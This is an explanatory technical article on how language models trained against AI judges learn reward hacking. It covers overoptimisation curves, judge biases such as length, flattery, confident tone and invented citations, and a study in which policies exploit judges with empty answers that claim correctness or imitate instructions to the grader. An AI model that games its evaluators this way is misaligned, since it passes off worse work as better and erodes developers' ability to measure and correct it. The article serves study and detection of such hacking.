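# Reward hacking against AI judges in preference finetuning, and how frozen validation judges and human checks detect it

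## How a language model is trained on an AI judge's preferences

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise its training score without improving what its developers meant the score to measure, and sometimes while making it worse. It is a practical problem in preference finetuning, the stage of training that makes a language model's responses more like the ones people prefer. Developers once relied on people to judge responses at this stage, but much of this work is now done by an AI judge, a second model that scores or compares the first model's responses. Where the judge's preferences differ from people's, training moves the model toward the judge's preferences.

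Preference finetuning follows two earlier stages of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In supervised finetuning, it learns to answer questions and follow instructions by imitating example responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct example to copy. It also notes that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and preference finetuning relies on this. The model being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects actions, which here are whole responses.

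### From comparisons to a score

Training starts with preference data, which consists of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked about the president of South Africa. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that because such labels are relative, the model can still learn from a comparison when both responses are correct or both are wrong. Some labellers also mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training.

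A reward model turns such labels into a number for any single response. The usual kind rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

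Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 7 means little without another score to compare it with.

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to minimise −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>r</sub>)), where *y*<sub>c</sub> is the chosen response and *y*<sub>r</sub> the rejected one. This loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training pushes the model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. When people provide the labels and the reward model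 then guides reinforcement learning, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT.

### A language model as the judge

The other common kind of judge needs no preference data of its own. Developers prompt a general-purpose language model to act as an assessor, and include the user's question and the responses in the prompt. Lambert reprints an influential example from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The judge is told to choose the better of two answers, considering their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It is also told to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to explain its choice briefly before giving a verdict of A, B or tie. Developers often set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero so that repeated verdicts vary less.

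A judge can instead score one response at a time, for instance from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). Scoring eight responses takes eight gradings, while comparing every response with every other takes 28 comparisons. But single scores are coarser, since a judge can sometimes easily tell two responses apart side by side even though both earn a 4. Developers can convert either format into the other. UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI judgements, contains a model's ratings of several responses to each prompt, which can be turned into preference pairs by matching the top-rated response with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. Pairwise verdicts can be turned into a score for each response by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them.

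Many judges also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading a response. Lambert reproduces one that accompanies a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its ten items are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and the rest are looser principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail. In another scheme, a language model writes between 7 and 20 criteria for each science question, with positive weights for desirable content and negative weights for common mistakes. Rubrics let developers apply reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer key. They also make a verdict easier to inspect, but the judge still has to make subjective decisions, such as whether a museum proposal "conveys a sense of intrigue".

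AI labels have replaced human ones in large part because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for this substitution. Anthropic's researchers wrote a set of principles and had a model use them to criticise and revise its own responses. A model then picked the better of two responses according to those principles, and its picks became the preference data.

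Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI judge does, which leaves open how well the two agree and how any bias affects later training. They report results in which RLAIF matched RLHF on summarisation and dialogue. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Bias is the greater problem for reward hacking because it pushes the policy the same way every time, whereas random errors tend to cancel over many thousands of comparisons. Lambert notes that companies still regard human data as a substantial competitive advantage. Some researchers send the difficult cases to people and the rest to a model.

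### From the verdict to the policy

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers rarely let it chase the score alone. They also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model, and they measure the movement by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

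Here π is the policy and π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, and each assigns a probability to every possible response. If the two agree exactly, the divergence is zero. If the starting model gives two responses with equal probability and the trained policy gives the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. It becomes large when the policy favours responses that the starting model would almost never have produced. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so developers sample responses from the policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

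A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Its predecessor in most RLHF work, proximal policy optimisation, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of responses to the same prompt, so that each response competes with its siblings. The *advantage* of response *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

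$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

*OR Else* (2026) explains that a response has a positive advantage if it scored above the group's mean and a negative advantage if it scored below. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and it limits the incentive to make a large change in one step. According to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, GRPO also puts the KL penalty directly in the loss, whereas earlier practice subtracted it from the reward.

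For example, a training prompt might be "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The policy writes four responses, and the judge scores each out of ten.

| Response | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct steps, with a warm closing line | 8 | +1.63 |
| B: the same steps, without the closing line | 6 | 0 |
| C: correct steps, but no warning about hot water | 5 | −0.82 |
| D: vague advice to "use a good stain remover" | 5 | −0.82 |

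The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.22. Every token of response A receives the same advantage of +1.63, because the score doesn't show which part of the response earned it. The judge gave A two more points than B because of A's closing line, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to end its answers warmly, whether or not people with stained shirts want that. The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts, the judge scores those answers, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches.

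If all four responses had scored 6, every advantage would be zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard. But scores of 6.1, 6.0, 5.95 and 5.95 would give the same advantages as the scores in the table, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small gaps up to the same size as large ones. When nothing else separates the responses, a weak but consistent preference for warm endings can therefore affect the policy about as much as a strong one. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

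Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, reaches the policy by a shorter route. Its inventors started from the same objective, reward minus β times the divergence, and used the fact that its best possible policy has an exact form: the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that equation around expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference. The result is a loss that developers can compute directly from labelled pairs:

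$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose response A is chosen and C is rejected, with β at 0.1. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both ratios are one and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of C by 3, the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between these two changes, and Lambert warns that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected response's falling further.

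In ordinary DPO, the judge gives all its verdicts before training begins, and they form a fixed dataset. Unlike in GRPO, the judge doesn't score new responses from the policy during training. The policy can still learn any consistent bias in the labels, and online versions of DPO do collect new verdicts from a judge as the policy changes.

### Reward hacking and overfitting

Reward hacking resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The web edition of Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes the two by whether the measure stays valid. In overfitting, accuracy remains a valid measure of the task, but it rises on the training data and falls on held-out data. Over-optimisation is Lambert's term for pushing too hard on an imperfect reward. The policy gets better at earning the judge's score, but that score no longer reflects what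 users want.

In the wine-stain case, an overfitted policy would have memorised its answer about wine and fail on coffee. A reward-hacking policy would add a warm closing line to its answers about wine, coffee and everything else, so its score would rise even on prompts it had never seen. Testing on new prompts, the standard safeguard against overfitting, therefore does not reveal reward hacking unless a different evaluator grades the answers. Overfitting can also precede reward hacking, because a reward model that overfits its preference data acquires errors that the policy may later exploit.

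### Three evaluators and two uses of "frozen"

Three kinds of evaluator can judge a policy. The *training judge* supplies the reward or preference labels used to train it. A *validation judge* also grades the policy's responses, but its grades are used only for measurement and never enter the reward. In A/B comparisons, human raters see two responses to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the better one. Both judges are substitutes for human raters, who usually cost too much to use for more than occasional samples. Lambert cites an early use of two judges at Anthropic, where researchers in 2022 split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against the first model, and its gains in that model's scores eventually stopped carrying over to the second's.

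Developers may freeze either judge by holding its weights, prompt, rubric and sampling settings fixed for the whole period of comparison. If the training judge is frozen, any blind spot, a kind of response that it reliably scores too high, remains while repeated updates train the policy to produce more of those responses. A judge's good record on the original preference data offers limited protection because, as Liu and colleagues explain, an optimised policy can come to favour responses that were rare in that data or absent from it.

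Freezing the validation judge makes its scores comparable across checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). Suppose the policy's win rate against the starting model, as scored by this judge, is 60% at one checkpoint and 52% at a later one. If the prompts are the same and the drop is larger than chance would produce, the policy has changed, because the judge has not. If someone had reworded the judge's instructions between the two measurements, the new wording could also explain the drop. A judge used through a company's online interface stays frozen only as long as the company keeps the same model version behind it.

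## Why judge scores and human preferences diverge as optimisation continues

A judge's score for a response has three components:

$$S(x,y) = Q(x,y) + B(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

Here *Q* is the response's true quality, meaning how much people would like it, on the judge's scale. *B* is systematic bias, such as the extra points a judge gives to any answer with a warm closing line. The last term, ε, is noise, meaning error that follows no pattern across responses. Even a frozen judge at temperature zero has noise in this sense; for example, it may always score one particular answer half a point too high for reasons that apply to no other answer.

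### Selecting for the score also selects for error

In best-of-*n* sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a judge, the policy writes *n* responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. That response usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrated it. The judge's errors are therefore more favourable for the selected responses than for the average response, even if they average zero overall. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection and stores the results in the policy's weights.

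Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the size of this effect for a simple case, in which quality and total error (*Z* = *B* + ε) are independent and both follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. If both average zero, the expected quality of a response with score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

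When quality and error have equal variance, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. Suppose each has a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores 2.5 points above average, of which 1.25 points are quality and 1.25 are error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 scores 4.6 points above average, of which 2.3 are quality. The score overstates the gain by more as the number of responses grows, but quality keeps rising, and choosing by score is still better than choosing at random.

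Gao and colleagues call this *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They point out that it cannot explain a fall in quality, because under these assumptions a higher score always means higher quality.

### What turns slower gains into decline

Quality can fall if the policy moves toward responses on which the judge makes larger errors. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, so the judge may learn that longer is better without limit. That rule works until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data. Beyond that point, extra length raises the score without helping the reader. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which superficial signs of quality dominate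 the score on responses unlike those in the evaluator's training data.

A bias can also raise the score for changes that lower quality. Suppose that replacing an honest caveat with a confident claim adds two points of bias to the score but lowers quality by one point. The score then rises by one point. Training reinforces such changes because the score rises whenever the gain in bias exceeds the loss in quality.

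Rare but very large errors in the judge's scores also cause divergence. If one in a thousand of the starting model's responses receives 1,000 undeserved points, a policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the average score by nine points, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.014. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning errors whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no better than it. By contrast, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit.

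*Catastrophic Goodhart* also reports tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chat model, and then searched for sequences that the larger reward model would score very highly. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by a few hundredths of a point. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a heavy tail could still exist. But if errors are light-tailed, the declines that other researchers have measured must have another cause, which Kwa and colleagues think is dependence between error and quality.

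Theorists disagree about how much that dependence matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that when quality and error are both light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. This cannot hold for every kind of dependence, because Kwa and colleagues describe a light-tailed counterexample. Their judge scores very good and very bad responses exactly and errs only on middling ones, where its errors average zero. The highest scores go mostly to middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, so even strict selection yields mostly middling responses. For heavy-tailed error, Majka and El-Mhamdi do find a case of overoptimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for several families of distributions, in which optimisation stays useful while quality has the heavier tail, becomes useless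 as the error's tail thickens, and can eventually become harmful.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Tracking how quality changes during optimisation takes far more human labels than researchers could afford, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI simulated human judgements with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as training judges. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each training judge and tracked both scores. The training judge's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

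Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Two formulas fit the gold score's gain over the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the decline offsets that rise. (This β is not the KL penalty strength, which has the same symbol.) The square root matters because, for best-of-*n* selection, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, while the expected maximum of *n* Gaussian scores grows roughly as the square root of log *n*. In the Gaussian case the gain is therefore close to linear in *d*, and the β term measures the departure from that line.

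Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25 points. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. At *d* = 5, the gain is back to zero.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the peak is at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, with a height of β*e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. The same coefficients would give a peak at *d* = 54.6. The coefficients are fitted separately for each method, so this doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement. When they plotted the gold score against the training judge's score, the two methods looked much more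 alike. KL divergence can track one method's progress, but it is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised.

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then found that it held up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger training judges were harder to exploit. As their size increased, β fell smoothly, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the best-of-*n* example, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 would move the peak from *d* = 2.5 to 5 and double its height to 2.5 points. More preference data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because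 it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Average scores hide erratic changes on individual prompts. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A training judge with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100 answers, the top one was a tornado, which the training judge scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

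Gao and colleagues attribute the steady shortfall captured by α mainly to regressional Goodhart, and the decline captured by β mainly to errors on unfamiliar responses. Their experiment does not measure divergence between the gold model and the people it imperfectly stands in for. The curves therefore show when further optimisation stops raising a larger reward model's score, which may be before or after human readers stop seeing improvement.

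### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They proved that, in a simplified Gaussian model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Moving the policy further helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*. Beyond that point the judge has no more information to give, and further movement risks exploiting its errors.

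The experiments tested the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log *M*. That quantity grows by only 40% when the data grows 500-fold, so adding labels postpones the peak only slowly. The exact shape is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest judge (it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%). The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

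The general pattern also appears with reference standards other than a gold reward model. In Anthropic's split-dataset experiment, gains stopped carrying over to the second reward model at about 150,000 training samples, according to Lambert. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes GRPO training on legal questions with known answers. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a small reading does not rule out a serious decline. That figure isn't directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' values because training programs calculate KL divergence in different ways.

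Policy size may matter more than the 2022 results suggested. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge as the reference standard. When the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached its best reference rating around step 320, and an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best around step 130. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. But the peaks here are measured in training steps, while those in the 2022 results were measured in KL divergence, so the two findings may be compatible.

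### Why accuracy on fixed comparisons is not enough

Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with human labels on a fixed set of comparisons. This agreement rate is a poor measure of how well the judge scores responses that are rare in the set, and optimisation can make those responses common.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a policy that has three possible responses. Response A has quality 0.9 and B has 0.6, and the starting model gives each of them 49% of the time. Response C has quality 0.4 and appears 2% of the time, but it has a spurious feature that the judge rewards. With scores of 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C, the judge still picks the better of two different responses from the starting model 92% of the time. The table shows the optimal policy for the judge's score as the KL penalty weakens.

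| Strength of KL penalty | Share of response C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Quality rises at first because the policy shifts from B to A, which the judge correctly prefers. Then C becomes the most common response. The judge has not changed, but when two responses from the final policy differ, it almost always prefers the worse one.

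Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. A judge that slightly misranks many similar responses may do little harm, while one that greatly overrates a single type of response can ruin a policy even if its accuracy is higher.

Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. They saved one reasoning judge at several stages of its own training. A version that agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of fixed comparisons produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Judges that reasoned before answering were also more accurate than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The reference judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, which may have biased the ratings towards the verdict-only judges. When a different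 judge compared outputs in two of those settings, policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle which type of judge trains better policies.

### How good a judge would have to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could never do harm. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

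$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

*J* is the average reward that a policy earns. A proxy reward is *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise *J* under the proxy while lowering *J* under the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when their true rewards differ.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

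That safety disappears when policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans the bedroom on half of all days and the kitchen every day. It earns 0.5 from the two-room proxy and a true reward of 1.5. Another cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and earns 0.6 on both measures. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that may act randomly, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward doesn't remove the problem.

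The result applies to language models because they sample their responses at random. A policy's average score is the average of its responses' scores, weighted by their probabilities. Because these probabilities can vary continuously, any difference between the judge's scores and true quality, other than a change of scale, means that some policy will have a higher average score than another but lower average quality. Every realistic judge's scores differ from true quality in this way.

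Hackability means only that some change could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Training may never reach such a change, and Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with true reward under a base policy and counts reward hacking only when optimisation leaves true reward below that policy's level. In the best-of-*n* example above, quality starts to fall at *d* = 2.5, but hacking in this sense would begin only after *d* = 5, so a developer who waited for it would have lost the entire gain.

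### Overoptimisation in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the same rise and fall, even though it doesn't train the policy against a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 was the reference standard, comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from their starting models, their win rates rose and then declined. With weak penalties, the best result often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

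Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in *d* fitted them about as well. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest deteriorated less, especially under IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses instead of rewarding ever wider margins. A DPO policy implies a reward for each response, and Rafailov and colleagues checked how accurately those rewards ranked the labelled pairs. Among models of the same size, that accuracy did not predict the win rate.

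DPO has a different cause of divergence from reinforcement learning. Its loss constrains only the relative probabilities of responses in the dataset. Suppose a dataset contains two responses that are equally likely under the starting model, and labellers preferred each one once. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the two equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with the other 98% on a third response that nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and both related methods moved substantial probability to such unseen responses.

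Online DPO reduces this problem by collecting verdicts on the policy's current responses, but the policy can then exploit the judge that supplies them. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments with online DPO, policies ended an average of 60 Elo points (a rating based on wins and losses) below their best reference rating with verdict-only judges, and 130 points below with reasoning judges. Yet when the researchers varied the KL penalty with a verdict-only judge, the weakest penalty they tried gave the highest reference rating. Those runs were shorter, and their reference ratings may not have peaked yet.

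## Which weaknesses of a judge a policy learns to exploit

AI judges have many known biases, but a policy in training may exploit only one or two of them. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes, so the size of a bias alone doesn't determine whether the policy learns to exploit it.

### Biases that researchers have measured

To measure a judge's bias, researchers change a feature of a response that should not affect the verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on pairs of responses that people had compared. For most features, a language model rewrote each pair so that the worse response gained the feature, such as extra length, and the better response lost it. A stronger model then checked that the better response was still better. The table shows the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the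 rewriting, for two general-purpose models and two reward models.

| Feature given to the worse response | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.2% | 30.5% | 15.5% | 38.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 35.2% |
| Confident tone | 5.9% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Flattery or agreement with the user | 8.1% | 14.8% | 13.7% | 19.8% |
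| Citations | 3.1% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 6.3% |

Both reward models agreed with people on 83% of the original pairs. But across all the biases tested, the second lost about twice as large a share of its correct verdicts as the first.

These percentages include some instability that isn't bias. Across all the tests, the changes made 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts correct, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. For the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118.

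Newer judges resist some of these features when a question has a factual answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of answers in which only the wrong one had an appealing feature. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 99% of the time when the wrong one sounded confident and 98% of the time when it had professional formatting, but only 79% of the time when it cited invented sources. For the smaller Gemma 4 26B, the figures were 93%, 91% and 51%.

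Zhou and colleagues found the opposite order: formatting did much more harm than citations. The tasks may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues tested formatting on arithmetic, which a judge can check for itself, and citations on general-knowledge questions, where a source looks like evidence. Their figures also include questions the judge would have got wrong anyway.

Evidence that judges prefer their own style is weaker. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a 10–25% effect favouring responses from the judge's own model family, but labels its figures "reported or expected" and did not measure this one.

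Unsupported self-praise works on some judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a small maths model acting as judge accepted a response that claimed to be correct but contained no answer on 90% of 471 problems. Larger judges can make similar mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average and GPT-4o 15% of the time.

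Many judges also favour a response because of its position in the prompt. A policy cannot choose where its response appears, so randomising the order prevents it from exploiting this bias.

### Predicting the first exploit from exposure

A judge's weakness does no harm in training if the policy never writes the kind of response that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues, at Columbia University, therefore combined the two rates into a measure called *exposure*:

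$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of responses in a training step, and *p̂* is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a given pattern. FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards for that pattern in each step at the start of training.

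For example, one of their policies opened 2.13% of its responses with an unsupported claim of expertise, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. The same policy wrote a bare claim of correctness in 0.59% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. At 256 responses per step, the exposures are 3.3 and 1.4 accepted responses. The first pattern should therefore earn rewards more than twice as often, even though the judge is weaker against the second. The policy did start exploiting the first pattern at step 60.

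To test the measure, the researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge with access to the reference answer accepted or rejected each response, and its verdict was the only reward, with no KL penalty. A rule-based checker that played no part in training recorded whether each response was actually correct. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty response, including stray symbols, gibberish, claims of correctness and text that imitates instructions to the grader.

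Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses fitted any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers introduced the patterns through finetuning. They trained the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each level. Each pattern's frequency therefore changed between versions, while the judge's weakness to it stayed the same.

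There were 36 main runs. Four judges had six runs each, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. Three other judges had three runs each, all on hard problems. The last three runs used a policy without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table compares four predictors, all measured before training. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

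| Predictor | First exploits named correctly, out of 12 | AUROC in the 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's starting rate alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate has a high AUROC because it easily rules out the many patterns that rarely fool a judge. It is much worse at distinguishing among those that fool judges more often. On the three additional judges, exposure scored 0.995 and the false-positive rate scored 0.979.

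A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge, which its developers had finetuned to check answers, was more accurate than its base model (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. The policy exploited the finetuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the base model in only one.

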